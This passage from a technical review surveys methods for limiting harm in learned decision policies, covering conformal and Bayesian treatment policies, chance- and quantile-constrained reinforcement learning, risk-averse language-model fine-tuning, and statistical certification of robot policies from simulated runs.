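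Jin and Egami therefore use "selective calibration", which, for each kind of person, keeps only records from the arm expected to produce fewer flags. If the models are accurate, the share of people flagged equals the upper bound on harm. In a trial that assigns treatment by coin flip, this keeps about half the records for every kind of person, so the selected records resemble the population. In other trials, the method weights each record by the inverse of its probability of selection.

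With plenty of data, selective calibration gives p-values of about 5% for older patients and 15% for younger ones, so at α = 10% the method treats only the older patients. This achieves 15 of the 20 points of average gain from treating everyone. If the method kept all the records, even the older patients would have a p-value of about 17.5%, and it would treat nobody.

### When the guarantee is exact

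In a randomized trial with known treatment probabilities, the limit on the harm rate holds for any sample size, even if the models are wrong. Bad models only produce a worse ranking or extra flags. The claim that the method also achieves the best possible average outcome under the limit requires large samples and outcome models that become accurate as data accumulate.

In observational data, an analyst has to estimate the treatment probabilities, and the guarantee holds only asymptotically. Jin and Egami estimate the weights with a model, then adjust them so that the selected records match the full data on two quantities, one of which is the estimated harm among people the policy would treat. The guarantee holds if either the treatment model or the outcome model is correct, but it also requires overlap and records that include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

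In simulated trials with 500 to 2,000 records and α = 10%, the method's harm rate stayed close to the limit, while three other methods far exceeded it. One of the three maximized the average outcome without limiting harm. The simulations assumed the worst case, in which treatment harms as many people as the bounds allow. In a more favorable population, the method would still be safe but would withhold treatment from people it could have helped.

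### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Jin and Egami applied their method to an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their belief in it. Some then talked with a GPT model instructed to change their minds, while the others had a neutral conversation with the model. In the original study, the persuasive conversations reduced belief by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

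In the reanalysis, a good outcome was a final belief score below 50. The models used personal characteristics, the initial belief score and the text of the conspiracy theory. The reanalysis used 40% of participants for training and 40% for calibration, leaving 667 for testing. The permitted harm rate was 2.5%.

| Policy | Participants treated | Estimated upper bound on harm rate | Final belief below 50 |
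|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Conformal, for the best average outcome | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Conformal, for the most people treated | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |
| Treat 2.5% at random | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |

The first conformal policy withheld the persuasive conversation from 62 people and reduced the 17-point average gain by about 2 points. It favored people with firm initial beliefs, for whom the conversation was likely to make a large difference. Familiarity with AI and trust in it hardly affected who received the conversation.

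Based only on the two overall success rates, the upper bound on the harm rate from treating everyone would have been 10%. Using the personal data lowered it to 3.9%. That bound is an estimate with a standard error of 1.1 points, and the true harm rate could be zero, so it does not establish Jin and Egami's conclusion that treating everyone violates the 2.5% limit. The estimate for the first conformal policy has a standard error of 0.9 points, so this test could not confirm that the policy meets the limit either, and confidence that it does has to come from the proof.

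The proof requires that every input to the policy be known before treatment. An appendix lists "dialogue-length variables" among the inputs. If these measure the length of the experimental conversation, a policymaker wouldn't know them when deciding whether to offer the conversation.

The definition of harm is also narrow, covering only people who would have ended below 50 after a neutral conversation and at 50 or above after a persuasive one. A participant who would have ended at 60 after the neutral conversation and 90 after the persuasive one doesn't count as harmed.

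### A limit on harm to subgroups

*Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024) limits harm to groups rather than to individuals. A group is everyone with the same recorded characteristics, and a policy harms a group if the group's average outcome is worse than under the existing policy. The Average Conditional Risk (ACRisk) is the share of the population in harmed groups. If a population consists of two groups of equal size, and a new policy raises the average outcome by 4 in one and lowers it by 2 in the other, the policy's overall effect is +1 and its ACRisk is 50%. A policy that raises the average by 1 in both groups has the same overall effect but an ACRisk of zero.

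The true group effects are unknown, so the method averages the ACRisk over a Bayesian posterior distribution. Jia and colleagues call this average the Posterior Average Conditional Risk (PACRisk) and look for the policy with the highest expected outcome among those whose PACRisk is at most α.

Chance constraints are often hard to optimize, but this one simplifies. For each group x and possible decision k, the analyst computes two numbers from samples of the posterior:

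- b(x,k), the average gain from decision k compared with the existing policy;
- r(x,k), the fraction of samples in which that gain is negative.

A policy makes one decision for each group, so its PACRisk is the population average of r(x,k) over those decisions, and its expected gain is the corresponding average of b(x,k). Both are linear in the variables that record which decision each group gets. The analyst can therefore fit a complicated model once, then search for the policy without returning to the model.

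Jia and colleagues give an example with two groups and an existing policy that treats nobody. The treatment effect has a posterior mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10 in the first group, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.3 in the second. The probability that treatment makes the group worse off is about 16% in the first and 0.1% in the second. If the groups are equally large, treating both has a PACRisk of 8%. A 5% limit on PACRisk would allow treatment only in the second group, which cuts the expected gain from 5.5 to 0.5. Like any chance constraint, this limit ignores the size of gains and losses.

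In simulations with 50 to 500 records, a harm limit of around 5% gave better average outcomes than no limit, especially when data were scarce or noisy. Without a limit, the search changed decisions on weak evidence, and many of these changes were mistakes.

As with other probabilities averaged over models, a PACRisk of 10% may mean that a group making up 10% of the population is certain to do worse, or that there is a 10% chance that everyone will do worse.

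### Security scores in the Vietnam War

During the Vietnam War, the US military used the Hamlet Evaluation System to give each region a security score from 1 to 5. The system used three levels of fixed decision tables to combine 20 scores for matters such as enemy activity, public health and the economy. Air Force commanders consulted the security score when choosing targets, and regions with low scores had higher priority for air strikes. Dell and Querubin (2018) compared regions just above and just below the cutoffs between scores and found that the strikes were largely counterproductive, increasing insurgent activity and reducing civic engagement.

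Jia and colleagues asked whether data available at the time could have produced better tables. They used security scores from the last quarter of 1969, when commanders targeted 1,024 of 1,954 regions, and January 1970 measures of safety, economic conditions and civic society. The policy in this analysis is the rule that produces the security score, since commanders still chose the targets.

The old rule always gave the same score to regions with the same inputs, so the records lack the overlap that reweighting requires. The team instead used a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that assumes similar regions respond similarly, to extrapolate from regions that received other scores.

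They first changed only the final table, which combines military, political and socioeconomic scores, with regional safety as the outcome. As they loosened the constraint by raising α, the new table differed from the old one in more entries and the expected outcome improved. At α = 10%, the new table generally rated regions as more secure, which would probably have meant fewer air strikes. For safety and economic outcomes, it also gave less weight to military factors and more to socioeconomic ones. When they relearned the tables at all three levels, socioeconomic factors again gained weight for all three outcomes.

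The expected improvements come from the same model that chose the tables, and nobody can test them in the field. When Jia and colleagues used a prior under which effects vary more smoothly between regions, the model extrapolated further and raised the security scores more, although the direction of the changes stayed the same. In simulations without overlap, smoother priors led to policies that harmed more groups. The analysis also assumes that one region's score doesn't affect another's outcome, which is doubtful if insurgents can move between regions.

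### Individual harm and group harm

The two measures can differ widely. In the example with two age groups, treatment helps both groups on average, so the PACRisk of treating everyone approaches zero with enough data, but the harm rate could still be as high as 15%. If treatment instead lowers a group's recovery rate from 2% to 1%, the ACRisk counts the whole group as harmed, even though treatment can harm at most 2% of its members.

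More data reduces uncertainty about average effects in groups, but the bounds on individual harm narrow only if the analyst learns more about each person. Jia and colleagues also define an individual version of their risk, but they leave it to future work because the data can't identify it. Their group measure depends on which characteristics define a group, and a coarse grouping can hide harm.

A 2.5% limit on the share of people harmed allows a policy to harm every member of a minority that makes up 2.5% of the population. Jin and Egami note that calibrating within each subgroup sets a separate limit for that subgroup, though this leaves fewer records for each calibration.

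The available data often determine which method to use. Conformal Policy Learning doesn't need a correct model when treatment was randomized in a trial, but it can't evaluate a decision that nobody like the new patient has received. The Bayesian method can, and it also handles several decisions and outcomes on any scale. But where the records contain no comparable cases, the probability of harm it calculates depends heavily on the prior.

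### Worse than what?

When harm is measured against no treatment, withdrawing a treatment never counts as harm. If the persuasive chatbot were already in general use, moving to the first conformal policy would take it away from 62 of the 667 participants, and the share with a belief score below 50 would fall from 27.4% to 25.4%. If those estimates were exact, at least 2% of participants would be worse off, yet the measured harm rate would go down.

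Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, argue that harm is always relative to some reference, and they measure it against the policy already in use. Jia and colleagues use the same reference to measure harm to groups. Conformal Policy Learning can use it too if everyone currently receives the same standard treatment and the trial used that treatment as the control. Scauda and colleagues' framework also covers existing policies that give different people different treatments or assign treatments partly at random.

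It is harder to say whether individual harm should count at all once the average effect is known. Mueller and Pearl (2023) describe a treatment that lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points in both women and men. It saves 28% of women and kills none, while it saves 49% of men and kills another 21%, who would otherwise have lived. A real trial would not reveal these shares, so the example assumes extra data that do. A man who knows only these figures still improves his chance of survival by 28 points if he takes the treatment, so a strict limit on harm would deny him an option he has good reason to want.

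Scauda and colleagues don't claim to settle that question for the individual, but argue that women should have priority when treatment is scarce. Their method ranks groups by average gain divided by the largest possible harm, as Jin and Egami's does. In one of their examples, switching to the best treatment raises the success rate from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. The first group gains more, but up to 15% of its members could be harmed, compared with 5% in the second, so the second has priority.

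When treatment is scarce, such a ranking only determines who is treated first. But when the harm limit restricts treatment, people at the bottom of the ranking go without it even if there is enough for everyone. In the example with two age groups, a 10% limit leaves younger patients with a 70% chance of recovery, although treatment would have raised it to 80%.

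## Keeping a reinforcement-learning agent within a cost limit

The policies in earlier sections came mostly from records of past decisions. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial instead. It acts, observes the reward, and adjusts its policy to make successful actions more likely. In many tasks each step also has a cost, such as battery charge or strain on a power line, and the total cost C of a run should stay within a limit d. The designer wants the policy with the highest average return among those that satisfy

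P(C > d) ≤ α.

Because high costs are bad, this is the same as requiring the (1−α)-quantile of C to be at most d.

### Why a limit on average cost is too weak

Most methods for safe reinforcement learning limit the average cost, because averages fit easily into the standard algorithms. Suppose a run costs 10 with probability 0.9 and 110 with probability 0.1. The average is 20, which meets a limit of 25, but one run in ten costs more than four times the limit. A limit on the average can even favor the more dangerous option. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a driver choosing between two routes. The route with the lower average cost has a longer tail and is more likely to cost over 10, which would be a catastrophe in the paper's example.

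If costs are never negative, a strict enough limit on the average cost enforces the chance constraint, because Markov's inequality gives P(C ≥ d) ≤ E[C]/d. Using this bound to guarantee that the cost exceeds 25 with probability at most 5% requires an average cost of at most 1.25. A policy with a cost of 10 on every run never exceeds 25, but its average is eight times the maximum this method allows.

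The designer could instead score each run 1 if it exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, as with the bounds computed from old records. This is exact but gives the agent little to learn from. Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* that most runs score 0, and the agent has to fail before it can learn what to avoid.

### Tracking the budget or the permitted risk

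Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, in which the expected cost from a state is the cost of the current step plus the average expected cost from the next state. Quantiles don't average in this way. Suppose an agent moves to state X or state Y with equal probability. From X, the remaining cost is 100 with probability 15% and 0 otherwise, while from Y it is always 0. The 90% quantile is 100 from X and 0 from Y, which averages to 50. But before the move, the chance of a cost of 100 is only 7.5%, so the 90% quantile is 0.

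The probability of exceeding the limit does average in this way, provided that the state includes the remaining budget b, which is the limit minus the cost so far. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, write q(s,b,h) for the probability that the budget runs out, starting from state s at step h. If the policy takes action a there, at cost c, then

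q(s,b,h) = Σ P(s′|s,a) q(s′, b − c, h+1).

At the end of the task, q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. Working backwards from there gives the probability that the whole run fails.

A policy that tracks its remaining budget can also earn more reward. Suppose a delivery robot has two legs to cover and a cost limit of 25. The slow route costs 10 per leg. The fast route costs 5 with probability 70% and 15 with probability 30%, and earns one extra unit of reward. Taking the fast route twice costs 30 with probability 9%, which breaks the limit too often if α is 5%. A robot that fixes both choices in advance can therefore take the fast route only once. A robot that tracks its budget can start with the fast route and take it again only if the first leg cost 5. It never exceeds the limit and earns 1.7 extra units on average, compared with 1 for the fixed plan.

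The other way to restore the recursion is to track how much risk the policy may still take. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) does this for a process with known transition probabilities. At each step, the planner divides the permitted risk among the possible next states. State i gets an allowance qᵢ, and the average of the allowances, weighted by the probability of each state, may not exceed α. The planner chooses the division that maximizes the lowest resulting quantile of return. For the robot, a low-cost first leg needs no allowance because both routes are then safe. The whole 5% can go to the 30% of runs with a high-cost first leg, so each of those runs gets an allowance of 16.7%. The fast route would fail on 30% of them, so the robot has to take the slow one.

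The Q-learning method of Hau and colleagues learns such a policy without knowing the transition probabilities. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, give its central equation as

q(s,α,a) = VaR at level α of [ r + γ max over a′ of q(s′,u,a′) ],

where u is a level drawn at random between 0 and 1. Under any fixed policy, drawing a level at random and reading off the quantile at that level reproduces the distribution of the return. The equation uses this fact, but picks the best action separately at each level. To carry out the finished policy, the agent subtracts the reward it has received from its original target, then looks up the level at which the next state's quantile reaches the remainder.

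Both solutions enlarge the problem, since a table with 1,000 budget levels has 1,000 times as many entries. Luo and Delage also consider the policy of Hau and colleagues hard to learn reliably with neural networks, because it depends on both an action rule and an accurate table of quantiles. They restrict themselves to policies that depend only on the current state.

### When a coin toss helps

The robot may exceed its cost limit on up to 5% of runs, but the policy that tracks its budget never exceeds it. After a high-cost first leg, the robot could instead take the fast route with probability 5/9 and the slow route with probability 4/9. It would then exceed the limit on exactly 5% of runs and earn an average of 1.87 extra units instead of 1.7.

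Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study a constraint that requires an agent in a safe state to remain in the safe region for the next T steps with probability at least 1−α. They prove that this problem has an optimal policy that tosses a weighted coin between two actions, where the weights and the actions can vary from state to state. Two actions are enough because there is only one constraint. Randomizing averages the actions' returns and their chances of staying safe. For any mixture of three or more actions that meets the safety requirement, some mixture of two of them meets it with at least as high a return.

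A coin toss helps most when the available actions are either too cautious or too risky. An agent that can fine-tune its risk, such as by adjusting its speed, may gain nothing. Shen and colleagues report that flipping-based policies improved existing algorithms on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, under the same safety limits. In training, they replaced the chance constraint with a stricter limit on expected cost. Randomizing may be hard to defend after an accident, because the robot in the example would sometimes take a 30% chance of exceeding its limit when a safe route was available.

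### Limits met once training has converged

*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* was an early attempt to train a neural network against a quantile limit. It combines return and cost in one objective,

average return − λ × (q − d),

where q is the (1−α)-quantile of cost. The Lagrange multiplier λ acts as a price on exceeding the limit. Training raises it while q is above d and lowers it when q is below.

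Policy-gradient algorithms improve an objective by making small changes to the policy's parameters, but the usual formula requires the objective to be an average of sums of per-step terms, which a quantile is not. The 2022 method therefore adds an artificial cost to each step, chosen so that the average total equals the quantile. The right artificial cost depends on the policy, but it changes little if each update keeps the new policy close to the old one. Runs with very high costs are rare, so the method fits a Weibull distribution to the upper tail instead of relying on the few observed examples. The paper reports that the policy met the limit after training. Its theory assumes that the distribution of costs is smooth, which excludes an agent whose cost is always either 10 or 110.

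A more direct method comes from Li, Ruan and Geng (2024), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. If F(q) is the probability that the cost is at most q, and f(q) is the density there, then the gradient of the quantile with respect to the policy's parameters is

−∇F(q)/f(q).

The density is hard to estimate but always positive, so Li and colleagues drop it and keep only the direction. The correct update makes runs that cost more than the current quantile less likely. (The paper's formulas have the sign reversed and penalize the cheaper runs. This is presumably a misprint, since an agent trained that way would learn to raise its costs.)

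Li and colleagues also change how the multiplier moves. If the limit is 25 and the quantile starts at 110, the multiplier rises in proportion to the gap of 85. Once the policy is safe, the gap can't go below −25, even at zero cost, so undoing one early step takes at least three later ones. In the meantime the agent is more cautious than it needs to be. Their "tilted" update slows the rise when most of the recent quantiles have been above the limit, and makes the fall roughly ten times as fast for a gap of the same size. This recovers return, but the slower rise may also let the agent exceed its limit for longer early in training.

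Li and colleagues report that their method met its quantile limits and earned higher returns than earlier methods. They prove convergence under smoothness assumptions, provided that the quantile estimate adapts faster than the policy and the policy faster than the multiplier. However, the proof covers a simplified version of the update they used in the experiments. They estimate the quantile from the remaining cost at every state in a batch, instead of only from the cost of complete runs. In a task with a fixed end, little cost remains near the end of a run, so the estimate can be too low.

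A convergence proof doesn't bound the number of failures before the policy converges, and in practice training stops after a finite number of steps, possibly before convergence. Failures during training may not matter in a simulator, but every one matters on a real machine.

### Limits during training

Tangri and Calliess try to keep the agent safe while it learns. Their algorithm uses the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. If C has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and μ is below d, then

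P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²).

Keeping μ + 4.36σ at or below d is enough to ensure a failure probability of at most 5%. The same factor appeared in planning with only the mean and covariance of the rewards known. With a limit of 25 and a mean of 10, the standard deviation may be at most 3.4. If costs were known to be normally distributed, it could be as high as 9.1.

The agent can learn from ordinary runs, because the bound rises when costs start to vary more, even if no run has exceeded the limit. But the bound rules out many acceptable policies. Suppose a run costs 10 with probability 96% and 110 with probability 4%. This policy meets a 5% limit on the failure probability, but the inequality shows only that the probability is at most 76%.

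Estimating the variance requires the average squared total cost, which isn't a simple sum over steps. The algorithm adds the accumulated cost to the state, as in the budget method, and assigns each step the amount it adds to the square. If the first step costs 10 and the second costs 5, the first adds 100 and the second adds 5² + 2 × 10 × 5 = 125. These sum to 225, the square of the total cost of 15.

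Each update can change the policy only slightly, and Tangri and Calliess prove a limit on how far one update can push the policy past the Chebyshev constraint. That limit can be very loose, since it contains a factor of about 1,400 when the discount factor is 0.99 and the permitted change in policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0.01. The practical algorithm also solves an approximate version of each update, using averages estimated from sampled runs. A small batch of runs may contain no disasters even if the policy causes them regularly.

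The Chebyshev inequality gives no protection when the average cost is above the limit d, so the algorithm switches to reducing the average until it falls below d. An agent that starts with a bad policy may therefore exceed its limit many times before the main constraint takes effect.

Tangri and Calliess tested the method on a simulated walking robot with a limited battery, and on a frozen lake where the agent could cross deep snow with effort or ice at the risk of falling. They report that the method never violated the constraint during training in environments where the constraint could be met, unlike the methods they compared it with. The lake results come from five training runs of a million steps each. These results are encouraging but empirical, and the theorem alone doesn't guarantee zero violations.

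### Certifying the final policy

Lu and Yi's method allows failures during training in a simulator and provides a guarantee for the learned policy. The simulator must be able to sample the next state from any state and action.

1. For each state and action, draw n next states and build a confidence set of the transition probabilities consistent with them.
2. Round the starting budget down and every cost up to a grid, so that rounding can only overstate the risk.
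3. For each candidate policy, work backwards through the budget recursion, using the transition probabilities in each confidence set that make failure most likely. This gives an upper bound on the policy's failure probability, which Lu and Yi call a Bellman distributional certificate.
4. Among the policies whose bound is below α by a small margin, return the one with the highest estimated return. If there are none, return "unresolved".

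This is the rectangular construction from robust planning, applied to a failure probability instead of a return. With probability at least 1−δ over the simulated draws, all the confidence sets contain the true probabilities, so all the certificates are valid simultaneously. The designer can therefore choose a policy after seeing the data without a separate correction for the number of candidate policies. Even 100 states with three actions each allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ deterministic policies.

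Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total number of draws needed is proportional to

S × A × [ 1/((1−γ)³ε²) + 1/((1−γ)ρ²) ].

Here ε is the permitted shortfall in return, and ρ is a safety margin. The shortfall is measured only against policies whose failure probability, after rounding, is at most α − ρ. Halving the margin quadruples the second term. Lu and Yi prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

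The theorem assumes that each action has only a few possible next states and that a planner can find the best certified policy, though finding it may take an impractical amount of computation. The guarantee covers only deterministic policies, and randomized policies might perform better.

Lu and Yi tested the method on a battery in the IEEE 14-bus network, a small standard model of a power grid. The battery could charge, discharge or stand idle, and the cost measured overloads on the transmission lines. The probability of the total cost exceeding 0.3 had to be at most 15%. The comparison method used Markov's inequality to replace this limit with a cap of 0.045 on the average total cost.

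With 1,500 draws for each state and action, the certificate method produced a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000 draws, it produced the best deterministic policy in all 60. The comparison method produced no policy at any tested sample size up to 10,000. Even with a million draws, its average return was 4.455, about 0.2% below the best deterministic policy's 4.464. In this example, the certificate method's main benefit was therefore that it needed far fewer draws.

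Lu and Yi also have a version for randomized policies that doesn't estimate transition probabilities. It trains a policy by gradient methods, then tests it on fresh runs and returns "unresolved" if the test fails. With α = 5%, a margin of 2% and 95% confidence, the test takes about 18,400 runs, of which at most 4% may exceed the rounded limit. The test is valid even if training goes badly, but Lu and Yi don't prove that training will find a policy that passes.

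### The limits of exact answers

Computing a quantile exactly can be intractable even when the agent has no decisions to make. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, prove that deciding whether the quantile of a fixed policy's return is below a given value is PP-hard, even in a process with two states and one action. PP includes problems of deciding whether more than half of all possible random outcomes have some property, and its hardest problems are at least as hard as those in NP.

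A simple example shows why a quantile of the return can be harder to compute than the average. At each of 50 steps, a fair coin flip determines whether the agent receives that step's reward or nothing, and every step has a different reward. The average return is half the sum of the rewards. Checking whether the 5% quantile is at most c means determining whether at least 5% of the roughly one quadrillion equally likely subsets of the rewards add up to c or less.

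The hardness applies to exact answers. Lu and Yi's grid merges totals that are close together, but this rejects some policies that fall just within the limit. Simulation can also estimate a fixed policy's failure probability to within a percentage point in tens of thousands of runs.

When an agent learns by trial, its regret is the total shortfall, over all training runs, between the best achievable quantile and the quantile of the policy in use. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues (2025) bound the regret over T runs by a quantity proportional to (2/κ)ᴴ√T, where H is the number of steps in a run and κ is the smallest jump in certain cumulative distributions. With κ = 0.1 and H = 10, the factor (2/κ)ᴴ is about ten trillion. If each step's reward is at most 1, regret can't exceed H per run, so the bound is uninformative until the agent has completed about 10²⁶ runs.

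The 2026 paper improves on this by averaging the quantiles over a short interval below the target level and narrowing the interval as data accumulate. The part of the regret bound that grows with √T then depends on H² instead of exponentially on H. But another term grows with e^(α/ρ), where ρ is now the smallest gap, over all policies, between α and the probability of a return strictly below the quantile. With α = 5%, e^(α/ρ) is about 150 when ρ = 1% and about 5 × 10²¹ when ρ = 0.1%. The gap can be tiny in long tasks with many possible returns. For example, it is less than one in a million if every sequence of 20 coin flips leads to a different return. So the new bound can also be useless for long tasks, even though H no longer appears in the exponent. Narrowing the interval faster would reduce the exponential term but increase the √T term.

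Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues also prove that every learning algorithm has regret of at least order (H/ρ)√(AT) on some two-state problem, where A is the number of actions. In their hard cases, a small change in the transition probabilities moves the quantile from 0 to nearly its maximum. Lu and Yi's safety margin reflects the same difficulty, because it takes many runs to tell a failure rate just below α from one just above it.

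Low regret doesn't mean safe training, either. Both learning algorithms plan with the most favorable model that fits the data, which encourages the agent to explore. An agent that must respect a cost limit from its first run needs to plan with the least favorable model that fits the data.

### Failure rate or CVaR?

Many researchers constrain CVaR instead, which for costs is the average over the fraction α of runs with the highest costs. Unlike a quantile, CVaR depends on how large the worst costs are and changes smoothly with α.

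However, many safety requirements are limits on failure rates. If a regulator allows 5% of runs to cost more than 25, a policy that costs 10 with probability 96% and 110 with probability 4% complies, but its 5% CVaR is 90. A CVaR limit of 25 would force the agent to give up return for protection the regulator doesn't require. If the regulator also cares how far a run exceeds the limit, the designer could add a second limit, such as at most a 0.1% chance of a cost above 1,000.

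Training on CVaR also uses data inefficiently. Luo and Delage explain that the standard gradient uses only the worst fraction α of runs, so at α = 5% the agent learns from only five runs in a batch of 100. If those five returns are all equal, the gradient is zero and the agent learns nothing from the batch.

Luo and Delage address this by using quantiles to train for CVaR. CVaR is the average of the quantiles at all levels up to α, so they optimize a weighted sum of the usual CVaR formula and this average. Both parts measure the same quantity, so the objective doesn't change. But the quantile part can use one-step updates like those of Hau and colleagues, which learn from every run. Luo and Delage report that in tests where risk-averse behavior is easy to recognize, the combined method learned much more efficiently than the CVaR gradient alone and consistently did better than other methods.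 A designer can therefore train for CVaR and still accept or reject the finished policy on its measured failure rate.

### Tail objectives for language models

Training a language model from human feedback usually maximizes the average predicted reward, which lets many good answers outweigh a few toxic ones. The high-confidence safety test described earlier has a similar weakness because it limits an average cost. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) uses CVaR as the training objective instead of average reward.

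Each run starts with a prompt, each action adds a word or part of a word, and the reward comes at the end. Chaudhary and colleagues first fine-tune the model on positive or non-toxic text, because focusing on the worst runs from the start would leave it with few good examples. They then train on whole batches before gradually restricting each update to the runs with the lowest rewards. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point throughout.

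They tested this on GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older and fairly small models. The models had to continue film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity, and separate classifiers scored the text. The table shows four of their examples from the most negative or toxic prompts. Higher scores are better.

| Opening text | Score of opening | Standard training | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|---|
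| Film review 1 | −2.99 | −1.50 | 0.69 |
| Film review 2 | −2.92 | −2.84 | 0.29 |
| Comment 1 | −3.60 | −3.47 | 0.49 |
| Comment 2 | −2.57 | −2.49 | 1.36 |

Chaudhary and colleagues report that risk-averse training raised scores across the whole range of prompts, most of all on the riskiest. But a high score doesn't always mean a good continuation. The first review calls the film awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model continues it by calling the acting fantastic. This contradictory continuation scores well because the classifier measures sentiment.

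The worst runs come largely from hostile prompts, so the measured CVaR, like the earlier safety test, applies only to a similar mix of prompts. CVaR also doesn't measure how often the model gives a toxic answer. That requires a separate test with a toxicity threshold.

A stochastic-dominance constraint removes the need to choose a single threshold. In its simplest form, it requires that the new model exceed any given toxicity level no more often than a reference model does. Suppose the reference exceeds a toxicity of 0.5 on 2% of prompts and 0.9 on 0.1% of prompts. A new model that never exceeds 0.9 but exceeds 0.5 on 2.1% of prompts would fail, even though most people would probably prefer it. This amounts to a chance constraint at every threshold, with the permitted risk equal to the reference model's rate of exceeding that threshold, so the constraint is loose if the reference is toxic.

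## Certifying robot policies from simulated runs

Lu and Yi's last test, which runs a trained policy many times and counts the failures, works for any finished policy, no matter how it was produced. This suits robotics, where the policy is often a neural network too large to analyze directly. An engineer can run the policy thousands of times in a simulator, but perhaps only a few dozen times on the real machine. The statistics of the test are simple, but transferring the result from the simulator to the hardware is hard.

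### The worst of 59 runs

Suppose the engineer makes n independent runs and records the total reward of each. Every run has at least a 5% chance of landing at or below the 5% quantile, so the chance that all n land above it is at most 0.95ⁿ. The worst observed reward is therefore a lower bound on the 5% quantile with confidence at least 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which first reaches 95% at n = 59. This holds for any robot and any reward distribution.

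With so few runs the bound is cautious, since the worst of 59 rewards lies on average near the 1.7% quantile. With more runs, the engineer can use a less extreme reward as the bound. The kth worst reward is a valid bound whenever at least k runs fall at or below the 5% quantile, and the probability of this follows from the binomial distribution. At 95% confidence, the engineer can use the second worst of 93 runs or the 39th worst of 1,000.

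The same calculation bounds a failure probability. The upper bound is the largest failure probability at which a test would still have at least a 5% chance of producing as few failures as were observed. This bound is just below 5% after no failures in 59 runs, or one failure in 93. A policy that fails only 1% of the time still has a 45% chance of missing this standard in a 59-run test, because a single failure is enough to miss it.

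The engineer has to choose the number of runs in advance. Someone who sees one failure in 59 runs and adds 34 more, hoping to pass the 93-run test, gives the policy two chances to pass. A policy that fails 5% of the time would then pass with probability 7.5% instead of 5%.

### Bounds for the mean and the tail

In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) apply these bounds to robots and add bounds for the mean and CVaR. They trace the quantile bound to 1945 and note that many practitioners seem not to know it and use looser bounds.

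The mean and CVaR bounds require a known worst possible reward, because a disaster too rare to appear in the sample could otherwise lower either average by any amount. The method moves a probability of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from the best observed rewards to the worst possible reward. With 1,000 runs and δ = 5%, that probability is 3.9%. This may have little effect on the mean, but it gives the worst possible reward 77% of the weight in the average over the worst 5% of outcomes. With fewer than 600 runs at the same δ, the 5% CVaR bound equals the worst possible reward.

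Vincent and colleagues tested the bounds on three simulated robots: a two-legged runner, a four-legged walker and a swimmer. Each robot followed a fixed sequence of 20 actions from a slightly random starting position. The researchers computed each bound from 100 runs, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared the results with estimates of the true values from 10,000 runs. Every bound held at least 80% of the time, as intended. The quantile and failure bounds were close to the true values, while those for the mean and CVaR were somewhat loose.

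The settings were lenient, with 80% confidence and a permitted risk of 30%. The same simulator supplied the bounds and the values they were checked against, so the tests confirm the statistics but don't measure how a real robot would behave.

In another experiment, a simulated robot hand had to turn over an egg of uncertain weight and friction. Vincent and colleagues compared 20 plans, using 30 runs of each, and kept the plan with the best bound. That bound held less than the intended 80% of the time, for the same reason that bounds fail too often when used to choose among policies tested on old records. Computing each plan's bound at 98.9% confidence fixed the problem. For a 5% quantile and 95% overall confidence, the same correction for 20 policies raises the minimum number of runs per policy from 59 to 117.

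### Allowing for a wrong simulator

The certificate applies to the simulator, and failures may be more common in the real world. Vincent and colleagues let the engineer specify a gap η, the most that moving to the real world can raise the probability of a reward at or below any threshold. This gap is never larger than the total variation distance between simulation and the real world, so an upper bound on that distance can be used instead.

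As with total variation, the engineer subtracts the gap from the permitted risk. With a gap of 0.03, the engineer must certify the 2% quantile in simulation, which takes 149 runs because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 5%. The number of runs rises steeply as the gap approaches the permitted risk.

| Gap η | Quantile to certify in simulation | Runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 59 |
| 0.03 | 2% | 149 |
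| 0.04 | 1% | 299 |
| 0.049 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05 or more | none | no number is enough |

Simulated runs are easy to produce, so the main drawback of using more of them is a weaker performance guarantee, because the worst result in 149 runs is usually lower than the worst in 59.

Ignoring the gap between simulation and reality weakens the guarantee more when the sample is large. With a true gap of 0.03, the guaranteed confidence that the worst of 59 simulated runs bounds the real 5% quantile drops from 95% to 70%. For the 39th worst of 1,000 runs, it drops below 0.1%. The larger sample locates the simulator's quantile more precisely, so the bound has less margin for the simulator's error.

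Vincent and colleagues tested the allowance by changing how the four-legged robot's starting position was randomized after they had computed the bounds. Whenever the failure probability rose by no more than the stated gap, the bound held with the intended confidence. These tests were also simulated, and the engineer would still have to supply the gap.

### Measuring the gap

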